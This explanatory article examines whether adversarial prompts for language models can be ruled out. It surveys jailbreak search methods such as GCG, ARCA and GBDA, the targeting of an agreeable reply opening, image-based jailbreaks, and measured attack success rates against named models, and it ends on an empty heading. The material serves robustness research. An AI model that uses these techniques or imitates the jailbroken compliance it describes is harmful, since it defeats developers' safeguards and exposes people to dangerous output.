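# Whether Adversarial Prompts for Large Language Models Can Be Ruled Out

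## What it would mean to rule out adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to make a large language model produce output that its developer wanted to exclude. If that output answers a request the model should refuse, such as one for help building a bomb, the prompt is a jailbreak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes an early technique in which users told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying the harms of language models and asked for examples of what a model should not say. A single success proves that an adversarial prompt exists for that model. Ruling out adversarial prompts would require proving that no input makes the model produce excluded output. Whether this task is well-posed depends on what counts as an input, what counts as an output, and which outputs are excluded.

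### The model as a function

A tokenizer first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token as a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and uses these vectors to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text, one token at a time, until the reply is complete. The context length is the maximum number of tokens the network can process at once. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes how to train and use a GPT-type model in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode.

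Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Random decoding draws each token according to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that the network's computation is deterministic, so this draw is the only source of randomness. Fixing the random seed makes the draw repeatable too. Under greedy decoding, a language model is therefore a function M that maps a token string x to one output text M(x), while under random decoding it maps x to a probability distribution over texts.

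Developers then train the model to refuse. In the most common method, human annotators compare replies, and the developer adjusts the network's parameters to make the preferred replies more probable. The trained model is still the same kind of function, over the same inputs.

### A definition by predicate

Carlini and colleagues define an attacker's success with a predicate B, a test that returns true or false for any output text. A prompt x is adversarial if B(M(x)) is true, where M(x) is the model's output. Their own B is a crude search for words from a list of toxic terms, but any computable test could replace it. The definition ignores motive and style, so a plain question that happens to produce the excluded output is as adversarial as a string of gibberish that a program has optimised to do so.

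When decoding is random, the same prompt may produce a refusal on one occasion and the excluded output on the next, so Carlini and colleagues call x adversarial when the probability that B is true exceeds a threshold ε. The threshold must be above zero, because otherwise every prompt would be adversarial. The network's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any text up to the length limit can follow any prompt. Some decoders discard improbable tokens before sampling, which gives some texts a probability of exactly zero. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) also starts from the observation that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with nonzero probability, so it calls a model "controllable" only if, for each such sentence, some prompt makes that sentence nearly certain.

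The allowed probability of a harmful reply, ε, can be set anywhere between nearly zero and nearly one, and the choice matters in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without using any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9%. An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged one reply in ten thousand, most requests would be flagged at least once even if no reply were harmful. But the same judge gave a much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B, 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms do not explain most of the effect. Angell and colleagues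 point out that at a million requests a day, even a one-in-a-million chance per request yields an average of one harmful reply a day.

### Four different claims

The claim "This model has no adversarial prompts" can mean four different things, and people who argue about robustness often switch between them.

- Non-existence: for every token string x that fits into the context, the probability that the output satisfies B is at most ε.
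- Non-existence within a stated set: the same holds for every x in some set S, with nothing said about strings outside S.
- Cost: no search method, automated or human, finds an adversarial prompt within a given budget of time, queries or computation.
- Rarity: if one draws x at random from a stated distribution, the chance that x is adversarial is below a given rate.

A proof of non-existence would settle the other three at once. Nothing follows in the opposite direction.

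Proofs usually aim at the claim about a stated set, but for prompts that set is hard to choose. In image recognition, a natural choice is all the pictures that differ only slightly from a given photograph. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) notes that a prompt typically has no clean original around which to define such a set. Researchers instead define the set by which tokens the attacker may use, how many, and in what position. Carlini and colleagues let the attacker insert up to 30 tokens inside the user's own message, but not change the earlier conversation or the markers between turns. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, allow up to ten tokens in front of a passage from Wikipedia. A guarantee over either set would be worth having, but it would not cover an attacker who used one more token.

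Refusal training has been shown to increase the work needed to find an adversarial prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained three chat models never to output the word "purple", then ran a program that searches for a suffix, a run of tokens added to the end of a question, that brings the word back. For an instruction-tuned version of Llama-7b, the program needed a suffix of 20 tokens and 100 steps before the training, and at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps after it. Further training on examples of such suffixes raised the requirement to 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, but the program still found a suffix. Someone who had stopped it after 1,000 steps would have reported the last model as safe, which would have been correct for that program and that number of steps. A general claim about the work required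 is harder to support, because it covers every search method, including those that nobody has invented yet. *Taming AI Bots* defines what a user can make a model say in terms of how much of the text the user controls and the time allowed, for example one working day.

How rare adversarial prompts are matters for predicting what will happen in ordinary use, which is a different question from whether they can be ruled out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then estimates the fraction of queries from a given source whose elicitation probability is above a threshold. The paper's simulated attackers write all their queries beforehand, but a real attacker adapts to the replies and so does not draw queries from the distribution to which that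 rate applies. A low rate can also leave a very large number of adversarial prompts. If only one in a billion of the possible twenty-token prompts for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were adversarial, there would be about 10⁸⁵ of them.

### One example against all inputs

A single example proves that an adversarial prompt exists. Under greedy decoding, anyone with access to the model can check the example by running it once. Random decoding makes the check only a little harder, because a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply is enough. Jones and colleagues compute the probability of one specific harmful reply in a single pass through the network, and if that probability alone exceeds ε, the prompt is adversarial.

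Showing that a model has no adversarial prompts requires an upper limit on the combined probability of all the excluded replies, and the limit must hold for every prompt. Bhargava and colleagues explain how this differs from finding a prompt by using control theory, the study of steering a system through its inputs. They define the reachable set as the outputs to which some prompt can steer the model. Each prompt they find shows that one more output is in the set. With at most ten tokens, they could make the model produce the actual next token of a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time, and with at most four they made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. When they found no prompt for a token, either none existed or their search missed it, and the experiment cannot show which. Putting an upper limit on the set takes a theorem, and the one they prove covers a single self-attention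 head, which is one component of a real model. This matters in practice because Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find prompts that the leading search methods of the time mostly missed.

In principle, brute force could also prove that a model has no adversarial prompts. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length, a model accepts only finitely many prompts, so under greedy decoding one could try them all. *Småprat* (2021), a paper about a Swedish dialogue model, gives GPT-2's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens, so the number of prompts of length n is 50,257 to the power n.

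| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time to try all, at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | about 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | about 127 trillion | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |
| 20 tokens | about 10⁹⁴ | 3 × 10⁸⁰ years |

Twenty tokens make roughly one sentence. At a thousand tokens, a few pages of text, the number of possible prompts has more than 4,700 digits. Faster hardware adds only a token or two to the length at which every prompt can be checked, so a proof that no adversarial prompt exists needs an argument that covers astronomically many prompts at once.

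These figures count token strings, which outnumber texts because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives examples from GPT-2's tokenizer, which encodes "thanks" as a single token, although the tokens "tha", "n" and "ks" spell the same word. Someone typing into a chat window can submit only the tokenizer's preferred split, while someone running the model on their own computer can feed it any token string. A specification, the exact statement of which inputs the guarantee covers and which outputs must never occur, therefore has to define whether those inputs include every token string or only those the tokenizer produces from text.

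*Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) notes that tokenization replaces an alphabet of about a hundred characters with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in exchange for shorter sequences. It also gives each token a point in a continuous vector space, which makes it possible to interpolate between texts. Most points in that space don't correspond to any token, so an attacker confined to text can reach only the scattered points that do.

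### Three test cases

Suppose a developer forbids the word "purple" and a user asks the model to repeat it. If the model complies, the request is an adversarial prompt by the definition, however little ingenuity it took. Kim and colleagues accept this consequence. In their study, an output is unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple", and ordinary questions about grapes or hair dye count as tests. Before any training against the word, the chat model Vicuna avoided it on only 10.9% of such questions. Those who find this case too trivial can restrict the set of inputs. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* bars the attacker from using tokens that name the target, in experiments where the target is the class of a generated image. Under any approach, the user's own text should not count as output. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the case in which the control input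 itself writes the desired string, and B should likewise apply only to tokens that the model has generated.

The forbidden-word example also shows that a guarantee can hold for a product without holding for the model inside it. A few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing "purple" will enforce the rule for every prompt, whatever the model does. Kim and colleagues found that such output filtering worked where training and input filters failed. The filter only blocks the exact string it checks for, so "PURPLE" in capitals would pass, and so would the word with spaces between its letters.

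For a model that answers every prompt with "I don't know", the non-existence claim is true, since the only possible output does not satisfy B. Kim and colleagues mention the same system as perfectly safe and useless. So a language model can have no adversarial prompts, and any argument that such prompts must exist has to assume something this model lacks, for instance that the excluded text keeps a reasonable probability after some inputs. Developers want a model that is useful as well as free of adversarial prompts, so the specification needs a separate condition for usefulness. Kim and colleagues see no simple way to measure usefulness, and in their experiments they discard only defences that visibly collapse into gibberish or into one repeated answer.

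The last case is a harmless-looking question. Someone asks which household products to keep away from bleach, and the model replies that bleach mixed with vinegar gives off chlorine gas. This reply is a safety warning. Jones and colleagues use nearly the same sentence as an example of what a model should withhold, because in their tests the prompt asks how to make the gas. A predicate that depends only on the output has to either prohibit the warning or allow the instruction. Kim and colleagues grant that what is unsafe can depend on the prompt, but they study only strings that are harmful regardless of the prompt. Angell and colleagues give their judge both the request and the reply, which replaces B(y) with B(x, y) and leaves the rest of the definition unchanged.

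That repair works only when the context is in the prompt. If the harmful purpose exists only in the user's mind, or in a conversation the model never received, two people can send the same x and get the same y, one to clean a bathroom safely and the other to hurt someone. No predicate on prompts and outputs can distinguish these cases. The developer can have the model answer both people or refuse both, and a proof would show only that the model follows whichever rule is in the specification.

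## How programs search for adversarial prompts

Since nobody can try every prompt, a program that looks for adversarial prompts has to choose which ones to try. Most such programs treat the task as optimisation. They give each prompt a score, change the prompt to improve the score, and repeat until the model produces the excluded output or they reach a preset limit on computation.

### A score in place of a yes-or-no test

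The predicate B returns false both for a prompt that almost works and for a hopeless one, so a program that sees only B cannot tell which to improve. To get a score that changes gradually, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, drop the requirement that the model output a chosen text o and instead maximise log p(o | x), the logarithm of o's probability given the prompt x. Once o's probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding must produce o, because each token of o then also has a probability above one half and no other token can be more probable.

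The attacker still has to choose o. A complete harmful answer is one option, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, give two reasons against it. The model may be far more likely to give some other harmful answer, and a prompt tuned to one answer is no use for other requests. They target only the opening of the reply, a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. If o* is that opening, the program minimises the loss

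L(x) = −log p(o* | x).

A loss of 0 would mean that the opening is certain. If the loss is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, greedy decoding will produce the opening.

The opening is a surrogate for harmful content, which the loss does not measure. Zou and colleagues expect the harmful content to follow because a model that has begun by agreeing will probably continue with what it agreed to. They have the opening restate the request because an agreeable first word alone is too weak a target. A prompt that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make that word likely.

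### Why text cannot change by small steps

Minimising a loss is routine for images because each pixel is a number, and the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel, shows whether to raise or lower it. The program changes every pixel by a tiny amount, computes the gradient again and repeats. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that text does not allow this because tokens are discrete. No token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Even that can change a sentence's meaning drastically, as inserting "not" does.

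The network does turn each token into an embedding, however, and the loss varies smoothly with the embedding. *HotFlip* (2017), a method for fooling text classifiers, uses this fact to rank token swaps. Suppose the token at some position has the embedding a, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding is g. Swapping in a token with the embedding b changes the loss by approximately

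(b − a) · g,

the dot product of the move and the gradient. A 20-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary has about a million possible single swaps, and testing them all exactly would take a million runs of the network. One forward and one backward pass provide an estimate for every one of them.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the embedding moves away from its current value, but other tokens' embeddings may be far away. For example, if an embedding has a single coordinate e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token is at e = 0, then the gradient there is −2 and the estimated loss for a token at e is 1 − 2e.

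| Position of token | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −9 | 16 |

The estimate ranks the token at 5 first, but choosing it would raise the loss from 1 to 16. The token at 0.9 would almost solve the problem. The true loss exceeds the estimate by e², the square of the distance from the current token.

Later programs therefore compute the true loss for a shortlist of highly ranked tokens and keep the one with the lowest loss. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on tokens that make models malfunction, notes that HotFlip tests only one candidate per step, while its successors AutoPrompt and GCG test large batches to make up for inaccurate gradients. If both tokens are on the shortlist, the program picks the one at 0.9. But every token above 0.9 ranks ahead of it, and every token above 2 has a true loss greater than 1. If the shortlist holds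 256 tokens and the vocabulary contains 256 tokens above 2, those tokens fill the list. Every swap the program tests then makes the prompt worse, and it never tests the token at 0.9.

Jones and colleagues partly fix the problem by averaging the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens. Suppose the tokens chosen in the example are those at 0.9 and 5. Their gradients are −0.2 and 8, which average to 3.9. Because this slope is positive, the program ranks 0.9 ahead of 5. It also ranks the current token ahead of both, so it still has to check the true losses.

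### Changing one token at a time

Jones and colleagues published their program, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), in March 2023. It goes through the token positions one at a time and picks the best token it can find for each while holding the others fixed. It changes the output as well as the prompt, because the user specifies only a property of the pair, such as a French prompt with an English continuation.

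The gradient at an output token reflects how the token affects the text after it, but not how likely the token is to follow the text before it, so it omits part of the effect of changing that token. For the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is zero. ARCA computes exactly how likely each token in the vocabulary is to follow the earlier text, all at once, from the next-token probabilities that the network already produces. It uses the linear estimate only for the token's effect on later text.

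Jones and colleagues ran ARCA on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. ARCA found hundreds of prompts that GPT-2 continues with toxic statements about celebrities, along with prompts that make it switch languages or state falsehoods. Neither model had refusal training, so these prompts are adversarial in the general sense but are not jailbreaks. Many of the GPT-2 prompts caused similar failures in GPT-3, a larger model.

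GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues released in July 2023, targets chat models that refuse harmful requests. It leaves the request unchanged and edits only a suffix. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for every position in the suffix, draws a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, computes their true losses and makes the best swap. AutoPrompt differs mainly by picking one position first and testing swaps only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two programs, with the same number of tests per step, on 100 harmful strings that the model had to output word for word and 100 harmful requests for which any real attempt to comply counted as a success.

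| Method | Vicuna-7B, strings | Vicuna-7B, requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

The choice of positions therefore matters a lot when the target is an exact string, but much less when any compliant reply is enough.

GCG can also search for one suffix that works for many requests. The program sums the losses for several requests and adds a new one only when the current suffix works for the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues tuned a suffix on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it worked for 84% of 100 other requests.

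### Blending tokens

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), by Guo and colleagues, avoids jumps between tokens by working with mixtures of them. For each position, it stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the network the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities can change in small steps, so ordinary gradient descent works. At the end, the program draws real tokens from the final probabilities.

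This can fail with the loss from the earlier example. If the vocabulary contains only the tokens at 0 and 5, a mixture of 80% and 20% has an average embedding of 1 and a loss of 0. But the attacker can't submit a mixture, and the two available tokens have losses of 1 and 16. Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by adding random noise that pushes each mixture towards a single token. Some of the resulting texts may still fail after the program has minimised the loss, so they draw several and test each one.

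GBDA did well at fooling classifiers, which is what it was designed to do. It cut the accuracy of a version of the language model BERT that sorts news articles by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%. GBDA's zeros in the table above come from a harder task. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to make it choose any wrong category, whereas in Zou and colleagues' test the model must produce every token of an exact string, which is 16 tokens long on average.

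### Searching without gradients

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients, and the developers of most commercial chatbots keep those weights secret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: the attacker has the complete model, sees the probabilities of its outputs, or sees only the text it generates. If only the text is available, the search program must choose the next prompt to try without gradients or output probabilities.

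Some programs use a second language model to write the prompts. In a 2022 project described by Jones and colleagues, Perez and others trained a language model to write prompts that lead another model to toxic replies, and used a classifier to judge the results. Nasr and colleagues use two versions of this approach. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model receives a score for each prompt it writes, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. In the genetic algorithm, the program keeps a collection of prompts and uses a language model to write variations on them. Both methods work directly on text, which Nasr and colleagues generally recommend because they consider current gradient methods unreliable for language models. The prompts also tend to be readable, since the model that writes them learned from ordinary text. Jones and colleagues argue that their own method,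 ARCA, needs far less computation than using a language model to write prompts and is better at finding rare, specific behaviours.

People are still among the best at finding adversarial prompts. When GCG's suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of Zou's co-authors reworded those requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of test scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the genetic algorithm succeeded in 69%. The program therefore missed prompts that people could find, although a comparison with such a large crowd does not show that a typical person would beat it.

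### Why searches miss prompts that exist

In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded for 56% of requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each one. A single suffix tuned on 25 requests together worked for 84% of new ones. The two sets of requests were different but came from the same collection, so many of the individual searches probably failed even though a working suffix existed.

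A search can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that no single-token swap improves even though a better prompt exists. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, each either A or B, and the loss is 1 for AA, 3 for AB and BA, and 0 for BB. From AA, either swap raises the loss, so a program that accepts only improvements never reaches BB. Testing all changes to two tokens at once would solve this case, but a 20-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary has about 480 billion such changes.

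The outcome then depends heavily on the starting prompt. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, use GCG for a different purpose, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. They report that the starting prompt strongly affected whether GCG succeeded, and that prompts optimised side by side often ended with very different losses. Their own program develops several groups of prompts separately, so that variations on one early success do not replace all the other prompts. Using more starting points makes the search less likely to miss a good prompt, but a better one may still lie in a region where no group started.

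The surrogate goal causes another kind of miss. A model can begin with the chosen opening and then refuse, which gives a low loss but no harmful content. A model can also comply without using the opening, and a program that follows only the loss may pass over the prompt that worked. Zou and colleagues observed a similar gap when they optimised a suffix on four open models and tested it on other models during the run. The loss on the open models fell throughout the 500 steps, quickly at first and then slowly. Success on the other models rose during the first half and then declined, so the suffix with the lowest loss was not the best one to use on them.

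Researchers also need a rule for counting successes, and that rule can be a poor substitute for the predicate B. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the phrases on a list that includes "Sorry" and "illegal". This rule counts a reply of gibberish as a success, and counts a full set of instructions as a failure if it mentions that the act is illegal.

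Every method can test only as many prompts as its computing budget allows. GCG's standard run tunes a 20-token suffix in 500 steps of 512 tests each, for a total of 256,000 tests. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that is roughly one in 10⁸⁹ of the possible suffixes. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should assume an attacker with ample computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can defeat in 24 hours is not secure in the way cryptography is, where an attack would need more computation than anyone can supply.

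Limited access makes the other problems worse. An attacker without a model's weights can tune a suffix on open models and hope that it transfers to the closed one. Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, and these succeeded far more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggest that this may be because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's replies. If so, the low rate on Claude 2 partly reflects which models they could tune on, and is weaker evidence of how many adversarial prompts Claude 2 had.

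### What searches have found

The exact-string test gives the firmest proof that adversarial prompts exist, because a program can check the output letter by letter and nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. GCG found prompts that made Vicuna-7B produce 88 of the 100 strings and Llama-2-7B-Chat produce 57. It found none for the other 43 strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but such prompts may still exist.

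The evidence for the closed models of 2023 comes from transfer. Zou and colleagues tried 388 harmful requests with several suffixes and counted a success if at least one suffix worked. The success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% for Claude 1 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Even Claude 2's rate amounts to about eight requests, which is enough to prove that adversarial prompts existed for it. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without any suffix. These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the versions tested.

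Developers and researchers responded with defences. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their searches to 12 published defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the network company Cisco, is the broadest recent test of closed models. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can react to the model's replies. The prompts came from a Cisco collection of prompts chosen partly because they had worked before. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

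| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Cisco had earlier tested eight models with public weights and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks. The highest multi-turn success rate was 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2.

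Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-prompt rate, which corresponds to about 44 successful prompts. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing Cisco dataset without rechecking them, so some may be wrong. But unless all 44 are wrong, the test found at least one harmful reply from this model. Under random decoding, a single harmful reply also does not show that the probability of a harmful reply exceeds the threshold ε. Despite this limitation, the study is strong evidence that adversarial prompts existed for all 15 models.

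A successful multi-turn attack also fits the definition of an adversarial prompt, because the model processes the conversation so far as one token string. That string includes the model's earlier replies, which the attacker can influence but not write. The attack therefore refutes a guarantee that covers whole conversations, but not one that covers only a single user message.

Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded less often against Amazon's Nova models than its single prompts did, but this doesn't show that the models resist persistent attackers, because an attacker who is allowed several turns can always send one prompt and stop. About 680 of the single prompts worked on Nova 2 Lite, so an attacker who wanted the same content could have used those and done much better than the multi-turn rate of 7.89%. That rate covers only the attacks Cisco chose, and the best possible attack would do at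 least as well.

The results also apply only to the configurations that Cisco tested. The two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast differ only in whether reasoning mode is on, and the multi-turn rate is about half as high with it on. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may add. Chang argues in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that these protections reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Cisco sells protections of this kind, and the study did not measure their effect.

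## The 2023 test of search methods against prompts known to exist

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues tried to make chat models produce toxic text with two leading search programs, ARCA and GBDA. Both programs nearly always failed on the one model trained against harmful output. The researchers then ran the programs on problems that they already had a working prompt for. The programs failed on most of these too, so their failure on the model trained against harmful output was poor evidence that it was robust.

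### Low success rates on a chat model

For the chat experiment, Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from a public dataset and cut each off after a random number of rounds. The search program could insert 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question, and it succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The marker that opens the model's turn always came last, so the attacker never controlled the text immediately before the reply.

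| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Only Vicuna was trained against harmful output. Attacks on it rarely succeeded, either because Vicuna is robust and few or no adversarial prompts of this kind exist, or because the search programs are too weak to find them. The LLaMA results hint that the programs are weak. LLaMA had not been trained to avoid toxic text, yet ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time when its tokens came before the question.

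The rates are also slightly too high, because Carlini and colleagues counted any reply that contained the toxic phrase as a success, including one in which Vicuna swore at the user and then added that it was kidding. They found fewer than ten such doubtful cases.

### Testing the attack instead of the model

The 2023 test used a method from image recognition to separate the two explanations. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build a classifier that certainly has adversarial examples and check whether an attack finds one. The attacker may change a picture by at most a distance ε. The researchers replace only the last layer of the defended network. They train the new layer to put slightly altered copies of the picture in one class and copies at exactly distance ε in another, and they use the result only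 if it separates the two groups without error. Every copy at distance ε is then an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this check to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. In one case, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. The attack's code had a bug that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After the researchers fixed the bug and allowed more steps, the attack found an adversarial example every time. The defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the 60.15% its designers had reported to 1% or less.

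Passing the check does not prove that an attack is strong, and two flawed evaluations passed it. A good attack can also fail the check if the constructed problem is harder than the original. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare each attack with random guessing with about the same number of tries.

### How the GPT-2 cases were built

Carlini and colleagues used an unmodified GPT-2 and looked for solvable problems by brute force, following *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They took a passage p from Wikipedia, put many token sequences in front of it, and recorded GPT-2's output for each. If p is "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before it, GPT-2 will probably close the bracket instead.

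They kept passages of this kind, where the continuation is nearly fixed but occasionally differs, and chose the rarest continuation q as the target. The search program then had to find a sequence s for which

M(sp) = q,

where sp is the sequence followed by the passage. Any s that worked counted, whether or not it was the one that brute force had found.

The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and the length of the target also varied, which gave eight sets of cases. In each set, about one sequence in a million led to the target. When there were too many sequences to try, Carlini and colleagues drew a million at random. They presumably sampled in every set, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens.

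### What ARCA and GBDA missed

Carlini and colleagues report the average pass rate over the eight sets, first with the original number of tokens and then with two, five and ten times as many.

| Tokens the attacker controls | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

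ARCA failed in nearly nine in ten cases, although there were many solutions in absolute terms. If one token sequence in a million works, there are about 2,500 solutions two tokens long and 10⁸⁸ twenty tokens long. Allowing extra tokens helped, but ARCA still failed more than two thirds of the time with ten times as many tokens.

Brute force scores 100% only because it chose the problems. A continuation that it never came across could not become a target, so its score says nothing about how it would do on a fresh problem. If each random sequence works with probability 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least one of a million fresh tries succeeds is

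1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Reaching 95% would take about three million tries.

Even 63% may be too high, because picking the rarest continuation in a sample favours ones that appeared by luck. For example, a passage might have a thousand possible continuations that each follow one random sequence in a billion. A million random sequences would produce one of the thousand on average, and it would look like a one-in-a-million target. A second million would produce that same continuation only 0.1% of the time. This bias may make the cases harder to solve, but each still has a solution, because GPT-2 produced every target at least once.

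By the same formula, if the true rate is one in a million, random guessing would pass 11.1% of cases after about 118,000 tries and 3.1% after about 31,000, matching the search programs. ARCA did better than chance only if it tested fewer prompts than guessing would need to match it. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many it tested, so the comparison that Zimmermann and colleagues recommend is missing. In the original ARCA experiments by Jones and colleagues, each run took at most a minute on one graphics processor, which suggests that a longer search might have passed more cases.

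ARCA and GBDA largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, and Carlini and colleagues do not claim that they are faulty. In these cases, however, the attacker's tokens must control the output from a distance, because the fixed passage p comes between them.

The cases differ from a jailbreak in other ways too. The targets are harmless, so the test measures how well a program can steer a model, not how well it can overcome refusal training. The prompts are short, at most 20 tokens before the extra allowance, while a real user can write thousands. All the cases come from GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation. Carlini and colleagues argue that a program that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to succeed on a model with refusal training. Their chat experiment supports this, since ARCA did far better on GPT-2 than on Vicuna.

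The test shows that the search programs were weak, at least on problems of this type. Vicuna may still have had no adversarial prompts for them to miss, since weak programs would have produced the same low rates on a robust model.

### Pictures as prompts

To test the models themselves, Carlini and colleagues let the attacker supply a picture. A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors and feeds them to its language model, usually alongside the text embeddings. Because the attacker controls pixels instead of tokens, ordinary gradient descent works. They started from random pixels and tried to elicit toxic phrases from the same collection as before, using at most 500 steps.

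This worked in 100% of cases on all four models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. Asked how to kill a neighbour and get away with it, one model refused when shown an ordinary picture but gave advice, though of poor quality, when shown an adversarial one. The average distance between the starting picture and the final one was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. The other models' distances are roughly three to five times LLaVA's, although Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable.

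Mini GPT-4 is the most informative of the four because its developers attached the image component to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's parameters. Image attacks succeeded every time on a language model that had almost always resisted text attacks. The match is not exact, however, because the link that Carlini and colleagues give for the Vicuna in their text experiment leads to StableVicuna, which had additional training on human feedback.

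### From pictures to text

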